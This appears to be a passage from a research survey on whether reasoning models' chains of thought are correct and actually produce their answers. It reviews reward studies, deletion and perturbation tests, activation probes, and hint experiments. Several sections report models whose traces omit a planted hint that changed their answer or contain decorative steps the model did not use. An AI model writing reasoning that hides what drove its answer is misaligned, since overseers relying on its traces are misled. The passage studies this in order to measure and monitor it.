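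Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this holds more generally. Let $c$ be the share of a model's traces that are correct, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, and $\beta$ the chance after an incorrect one. R1's training algorithm compares each reward with the average for its group, so for a large group the average advantages are:

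$$E[A \mid \text{correct trace}] = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad E[A \mid \text{incorrect trace}] = \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the average advantage is positive for correct traces and negative for incorrect ones, so training should make correct traces more common.

Suppose half the traces are correct, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3. The average reward is then 0.6 and $\sigma$ is about 0.49, so the average advantage is +0.61 for correct traces and -0.61 for incorrect ones. But any trace that reaches the right answer gets +0.82, whether or not the trace is correct, and a quarter of the right answers come from incorrect traces.

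If training removed the traces with wrong answers and kept the others in the same proportions, 75% of all traces would be correct, up from 50%. But a quarter of the right answers would still have incorrect traces, as before. The argument is therefore a reason to expect more correct traces overall, but not a reason to think that a right answer becomes better evidence of a correct trace.

It also treats the probability of each trace as if training could adjust it separately. In a real network, an update that makes one flawed trace more likely can do the same for similar traces. Before reinforcement learning, the random-wall maze model was far more likely to find a right path after a valid trace than after an invalid one, so the condition on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ held. Yet right paths with valid traces became less common during training. Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce incorrect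 reasoning when their condition fails, but the maze result suggests that this can happen even when the condition holds.

### CoT-Pass@K

Wen and colleagues tested their view with a new metric. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem has the right answer. Reinforcement learning improves Pass@1, but the original model often catches up when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that this training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

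Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's right answers came from bad reasoning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. For a problem with $G$ attempts, of which $C$ have the right answer and $D$ also have correct reasoning:

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}} \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

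Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, 4 reach the right answer, and only 1 of those 4 has correct reasoning. Pass@4 is then 73%, but CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

DAPO-Qwen-32B is Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning on final answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model's Pass@K caught up with the trained model's as $K$ grew, but the trained model's CoT-Pass@K stayed clearly higher for every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap in CoT-Pass@K was largest on AIME 2025, which the original model can't have seen in training. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on easier mathematics sets, and it had none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

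The result depends on an LLM judge, because there were too many traces to check by hand. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from the May 2025 update of R1. It checked each trace several times, and Wen and colleagues reported results for counting a trace as correct if at least one check passed, if most passed, or if all passed. They also read some of its verdicts on the hardest problems and found them reliable.

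Random mistakes by the judge probably don't explain the gap, because they help the original model more as $K$ grows and so would tend to close it. For example, if 20 of the original model's attempts reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

Stylistic bias in the judge is a bigger concern. The judge learned from R1's traces, and the trained model's method copies that of R1-Zero. If the judge prefers long, self-checking traces, it could favour the trained model even when both models reason equally well. The judge may also miss many errors. When Pandit and colleagues tested R1 as a grader, it missed about half of the wrong steps in olympiad-level solutions, and the judge, which is much smaller, may miss more. Human labels on a random sample from both models would be a better check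 than repeated grading by the same judge.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see when the reasoning improved. The share of right answers that had correct reasoning began to rise almost immediately and kept rising, both on problems the original model could sometimes solve and on those it could not. But the answers improved faster than the reasoning. After 180 training steps, the model got nearly every attempt right on most of the easier problems, though a substantial share of those attempts still had flawed reasoning.

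This makes the two 2025 studies easier to reconcile. Guo and colleagues found that about half of the right answers had flawed reasoning after training, while Wen and colleagues found that reasoning improved during training. An outcome reward could improve a model's steps and still leave many of them wrong. Once nearly all the answers are right, the reward has little further effect, because all the attempts in a group get the same reward.

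### DeepSeek's own move to checked proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025), a paper from DeepSeek itself, describes the limits of rewarding models for correct final answers. It states that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning" and that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and judge flawed proofs to be valid. This kind of reward also can't be used for most proofs, because they have no final answer to check.

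To address this, they trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its score was to the experts' score.

The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score but justify it with problems that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. After they added its feedback to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

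DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when training R1 on reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them. Here, a neural verifier provides the main reward, with the meta-verifier as a safeguard. As the proofs got harder to check, DeepSeek ran the verifier on each one many times, used the meta-verifier to confirm the problems it found, and trained the verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

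The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}})$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high when the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the problems the model lists are real. The table covers the case where the format is correct and the meta-verifier fully accepts the self-assessment.

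| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rigorous | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 |

The model therefore gets a higher reward for reporting a fatal flaw in its proof than for leaving it out. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find the errors.

DeepSeekMath-V2 used a large amount of computing power to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts checked these proofs, so the scores don't depend only on DeepSeek's verifier. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof.

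DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that training can directly reward valid reasoning on very hard problems. But the reward depends only on the proof and self-assessment that the model presents, not on any reasoning it writes beforehand. A model trained this way could write many wrong steps before presenting a rigorous proof, and those steps would not lower its reward.

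## Whether the written steps produced the answer

When a model writes a wrong step and then gives the right answer, the answer sometimes came from somewhere other than the written steps. In other cases, the wrong step may faithfully record a mistake the network made. A grader who sees only the text can't tell which happened.

Correct steps also don't show that the model used them to get its answer, because it can write a trace with no errors and get the answer some other way. To find out whether the steps produced the answer, researchers have to change the text or the question and see how this affects the answer, or look at the network's internal activity.

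### Why a right answer can follow a wrong step

The table lists the possible explanations and whether each one counts against the faithfulness of the trace.

| What happened | Does it count against faithfulness? |
|---|---|
| The network worked out the answer without using the written steps | Yes |
| The network recalled the answer from its training data | Yes, if the model wrote a calculation instead |
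| The model guessed | Yes, unless it wrote that it was guessing |
| The model corrected the error without writing the correction down | Yes, because the trace leaves out something that mattered |
| The model corrected the error in writing | No |
| The answer did not depend on the error | No |
| Two errors cancelled out | Not by itself |
| The grader marked a correct step as wrong | No |

A "no" here means only that the error is not evidence of unfaithfulness. The trace could still be unfaithful for another reason.

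Errors that cancel are the hardest case. In the pens trace, the model writes 3 x 12 = 34 and then 34 + 4 = 40. Suppose a slip in the addition is equally likely to give any of ten nearby numbers. Two independent slips would then produce 40 about one time in ten, while a model that already had the answer would write 40 nearly every time. The trace is therefore about ten times as likely if the model already had the answer. How confident a reader should be that it did also depends on how often models have the answer in advance.

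In the zebra problem from the iGSM experiments, by contrast, the model got the number of animals wrong, but that number cancelled out through correct arithmetic. Anyone who followed the written steps would have reached the same answer, so there is no need to assume that it came from elsewhere.

Most of the known cases in strong models look harmless in this sense. In the physics study, only 2 of the 24 errors in traces with right answers undermined the argument. One of those two, in the trace about the muted violin, could still be a faithful record of a bad argument, since a model that reasons wrongly will choose correctly between "up" and "down" about half the time. The share of right answers with invalid traces therefore doesn't measure how often traces are unfaithful.

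According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Written steps can also be valid without having produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. One of the two arguments may be correct in every step, but the model also argued for the opposite conclusion, which suggests that it chose "yes" before it produced the reasons.

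### Deleting one sentence at a time

If an answer depends on a step, removing the step should change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied this test to 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They asked each model to think step by step, and they split its response into sentences. They then removed one sentence and asked the model to answer the question again using the remaining sentences.

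Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Basu and Chakraborty also gave the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share of sentences from which it still gives its original answer. If a model works through a single chain in which every step matters, necessity should be high and sufficiency low. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K.

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
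|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write "decorative" steps, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes steps matter. Unlike step accuracy, the test could show that an answer depends on a false sentence or doesn't depend on a true one. But both low and high values of necessity are hard to interpret.

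Low necessity may only mean that the text is redundant. Take this trace:

> 1. The boxes hold 3 x 12 = 36 pens.
> 2. With the loose pens, that makes 36 + 4 = 40.
> 3. Check: 12 + 12 + 12 + 4 = 40.

A reader can delete any one of these three sentences and still get 40 from the other two, so necessity is 0% even if the model used all three. The model can also work out the deleted step from the question.

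Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. On a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1%. They take this to imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as in the trace above.

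One of the paper's experiments suggests that redundancy affects necessity. It used artificial reviews with either one cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models with supposedly decorative steps, necessity was 3–18% with one cue and 28–35% with conflicting cues. The models were the same, so the rise must come from the task.

The test also shows little about whether a model used its original steps if the model works the problem out again during the test. Kimi-K2.5 probably did this. It solved 96% of the GSM8K problems when it wrote steps and only 2% when told to answer immediately, yet it recovered its answer from a single sentence 91% of the time. Few of those sentences can have contained the whole solution.

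A fault in the measurement can produce high necessity. When given the question and one of its sentences, the distilled R1 with 32 billion parameters gave its original answer in only 5.7% of trials, although a model of that size can often solve grade-school problems from the question alone. Perhaps the test format disturbed its answers. The natural control is to give the model all of its sentences and count how often the answer still changes, but the protocol doesn't include this.

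Basu and Chakraborty ran into a fault of this kind themselves. On a task about sorting news by topic, their program for reading answers first scored Claude Opus at 27% accuracy and 73% necessity. After they corrected the program, the figures were 86% and 3.5%. When a program misreads answers, they seem to change at random, and this makes the steps look as if they matter.

The conclusion about reinforcement learning is also doubtful. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as trained with reinforcement learning, but that model's necessity on GSM8K was only 10.9%. OpenAI hides o4-mini's trace, so the sentences that Basu and Chakraborty deleted must have come from the model's visible response.

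A step can pass the sufficiency test without containing any reasoning, as "So the answer is 40" does. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations (2026)* calls steps that are sufficient by themselves "shortcuts". The researchers remove them from a trace before looking for the smallest set of steps that still leads to the answer.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) address the problem of a model filling the gap differently in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They leave the text unchanged, train the network to forget what a step states, and check whether its answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends on information stored in the network. But this training can also damage related knowledge, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model used that step.

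### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) change the numbers in a step instead of deleting it. Their method credits a redundant step that would be enough to support the answer if the earlier steps were unreliable.

They cut the trace off right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and read off the model's confidence in the answer it gave after its full trace. They do this with the original step $s$ and with an altered version $s'$, first with the earlier steps $C$ intact and then with altered earlier steps $C'$. If $y^*$ is the model's answer, then:

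$$\text{necessity} = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$$

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\text{necessity}| + |\text{sufficiency}|\right)$$

Suppose a step states that the boxes hold 36 pens. With the earlier steps intact, the model's confidence in the answer 40 is 95% after the original step and 90% after an altered one, so necessity is 0.05. With the earlier steps altered too, the figures are 60% and 10%, so sufficiency is 0.50. The True Thinking Score is the average of the two, 0.275. On necessity alone, the step would score 0.05 and seem almost useless.

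The score uses absolute values, so a false step that pushes the model away from its answer counts as much as a true one that pushes towards it. The score therefore measures how much a step influences the answer, whether or not the step is correct. A trace could have 100% step accuracy and still score near zero at every step.

Most steps score very low. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, steps on AIME problems scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its own work.

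In one test of such a passage, researchers changed the numbers in the earlier steps but left the check intact. The check was correct and would have led to the right answer, but the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer. A step grader would have no reason to mark that check down.

Two further experiments suggest that the score reflects whether the model uses a step. When researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also calculated the average difference between the network's internal activity on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added that difference while the model processed an altered step that had not affected its answer. In the R1 distill, this changed a right answer to a wrong one in up to 55% of cases on one set of competition problems,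 compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. Researchers therefore seem able to change whether a model uses a step by adjusting its internal activity.

The method's main weakness is that it cuts the trace off after each step. An early step may set up a calculation that decides the answer a hundred steps later. Right after that early step, the model may be unable to predict the answer whether or not the numbers are correct, so the step's score will be close to zero. This could partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate and may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

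These results seem to contradict Basu and Chakraborty, who found that over 90% of sentences were necessary in two larger R1 distills. But the two studies used different models and very different problems, and deleting a whole sentence is a bigger change than altering a number. A long AIME trace also has far more room for repetition than a short solution to a grade-school problem. Until someone runs both tests on the same traces, neither figure can be taken as the share of steps that R1-style models use.

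### Reading R1's answer before it writes it

Another approach is to look for the answer inside the network. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b and the May 2025 version of the full-size R1. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

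- A probe, which is a small model trained on the network's internal activity, gave a probability for each of the four options.
- The researchers cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and judged whether R1 had indicated an answer.

On MMLU, the first two methods could often predict R1's answer from the start of the trace, long before the reader could. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace. For R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, they differed by 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

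A small difference in slope means that the probe and the reader rose at similar rates, but there can still be a gap between them, and on GPQA the probe stayed somewhat ahead. Still, the contrast between the two benchmarks is strong evidence that R1 often needs its trace for hard questions and often doesn't for easy ones.

In one MMLU trace, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's eventual answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. Those steps could all be true, and would then count as correct reasoning under step accuracy, even though the answer was probably settled before R1 wrote them.

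In another trace, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe at first predicted the answer for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. The written step and the change inside the network came at about the same time.

The study also bears on Kambhampati and colleagues' suspicion that models only imitate phrases such as "wait" and "aha". In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization in 2.0% of the steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. Such phrases are therefore more common when the network's answer is uncertain, which is evidence against pure imitation. But they also appear in the high-confidence traces, and the researchers found no consistent pattern in whether they came just before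 or just after a change in the probe's prediction.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probes predicted the smaller R1 distills' answers less accurately at the start of the trace. A trace on a given question may therefore contribute little to a large model's answer but be necessary for a small model's.

A probe's success doesn't prove that the model's answer is already fixed. The probe may detect an early answer that usually turns out to be right, while the steps that follow still check it and could overturn it, as happened in the Python trace. On MMLU, stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy. The remaining text therefore added little accuracy on average, though this average doesn't show which traces needed it.

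The method may also be harder to apply beyond multiple-choice questions. With four options, the probe only has to detect which one the network is leaning towards. The answer to an open-ended mathematics problem could be any number, and a network may represent parts of the solution long before it represents the result.

### Planting a hint

In the experiments so far, nobody knows in advance what causes an answer. Hint studies add a known cause by putting a suggested answer in the prompt. Researchers then check whether the model switches to that answer and whether the trace mentions the suggestion. If the model switches but the trace doesn't mention the suggestion, the trace leaves out a reason for the answer, even if its steps are correct.

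*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), the best-known study of this kind, used six types of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

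Other studies of R1 have produced very different figures. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young used the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues on 498 multiple-choice questions and got 74.8% for R1. Rates across the 12 open models in Young's study ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

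Part of the variation comes from differences in what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 responses, and the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rate also depends on which text the researcher reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. The 87.5% figure may be too high, though, because a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered.

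In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) looked at every response, including those where the hint did not change the answer. They gave R1 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as five birds on a branch. Without a hint, R1 got all but one right. The hints always pointed to option A, so they were helpful when A was correct and harmful otherwise. The weak hint was a user's opinion, "I think the answer is (A)", and the strong hint was a developer's note that the correct answer was A.

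| Hint | Mentioned when helpful | Mentioned when harmful |
|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | 6 of 146 (4%) | 89 of 299 (30%) |
| Developer's note | 2 of 146 (1%) | 283 of 299 (95%) |

The developer's note changed R1's answer from a correct option to A in 31 cases, and R1's written steps included the note in 30 of them. In one case, the steps correctly led to the raven as the second bird from the right, which was option B. They then cited the note's answer of A and described B as correct "under standard interpretation", but R1 answered A. The reasoning before the answer was right, the answer was wrong, and the trace included the reason for the mismatch, so a low score would not be evidence that the trace was unfaithful.

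The helpful hints are harder to interpret. R1 could solve the puzzles without them, so it may have had no reason to mention them. Cornish and Rogers reply that R1 still had to choose to ignore the hints, and that a faithful trace would include that choice. This standard is demanding, since no trace can include everything that did not affect the answer.

Their stronger evidence is about rechecking. Without a hint, R1 checked its work or considered other arrangements in about 62% of the puzzles where A was correct. With the developer's note, this fell to 45%, although R1 almost never mentioned the note. When the note was wrong, R1 rechecked in nearly every case. So the helpful note affected R1 without appearing in the trace. But the demonstrated effect was on how much R1 wrote, and the answer would almost certainly have been the same without the note.

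The rates for R1 depend mostly on which responses a study counts:

| Study | Responses counted | Share that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hint changed the answer | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Cue influenced the answer | 59% |
| Young | Hint changed the answer | 74.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Strong harmful hint changed the answer to A | 97% (30 of 31) |
| Cornish and Rogers | All strong helpful hints | 1% (2 of 146) |

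The first three rows count similar responses but still differ from one another, so the kind of hint, the questions and the classifier must matter as well. Cornish and Rogers ran R1 on their own hardware and don't give its size, so their figures may describe one of the smaller distilled versions rather than the full model.

All of these studies use artificial tasks and measure only whether a model can describe the influence of a cue, a limit that Chua and Evans (2025) state about their own work in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. A model might mention every cue and still write steps that it doesn't use to reach its answer. It might also use every step it writes but leave out a cue, for example if the cue led it to generate an argument and it then based its answer on that argument.

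### Sound reasoning that leaves out the deciding fact

Hint studies usually don't check whether the steps are correct. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie checked both the steps and the effect of a hint in *Correct but Incomplete*, a paper from the 2026 information-retrieval conference ECIR. They tested six small models, two of them distilled from R1, on school science, grade-school arithmetic and yes-or-no questions about facts. They added the right answer to the prompt as the user's guess, then looked for questions that a model got wrong without the guess and right with it.

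They took 30 such cases per model and read the reasoning in each. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Models | Cases | Trace omits the guess | Trace omits it and is logically valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two R1 distills | 60 | 56 | 32 |
| Four other models | 120 | 117 | 55 |
| All | 180 | 173 | 87 |

Therefore, 87 of the 180 traces gave a valid argument for the right answer without mentioning the information that had apparently changed the answer. In a four-cell table, all 87 would count as valid traces with right answers, the best possible result, and their step accuracy would be at or near 100%. This is the clearest evidence that a trace can have correct steps and a correct answer but still leave out part of how the model reached that answer.

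If a model guesses the answer first and leaves the guess out of its written steps, the steps are incomplete, but the omission is weaker evidence that they were unused. The guess may have steered the model towards a correct derivation, which then produced the answer. A student who looks up the answer to an exercise and works backwards to find the method may still have done the calculation, even if the written solution doesn't mention looking up the answer.

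The guess may not have caused every change. Without it, all six models scored below 45% on the yes-or-no questions, which is worse than chance. The researchers' program probably marked some answers wrong because of their format. If the guess made the models more likely to write a plain "yes" or "no", some of the changes would be only in format. The study also didn't test an irrelevant addition to the prompt, which would have shown how often answers change for no particular reason. Only one person, the first author, judged whether the traces were valid.

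Richards and colleagues claim only that such traces exist. They chose cases where they already knew what the trace should have mentioned. On an ordinary question, nobody has planted the deciding fact, so a reader doesn't know what to look for. The researchers argue that no current method can estimate how often such traces occur.

One suggested partial remedy is to rely on records of what a system does with outside tools, such as searches and calculations. If a model sends 3 x 12 to a calculator and gets back 36, the record shows that the calculation was done. It doesn't show that the model then used the 36. The maze models, for example, wrote out a correct search and then gave a different path.
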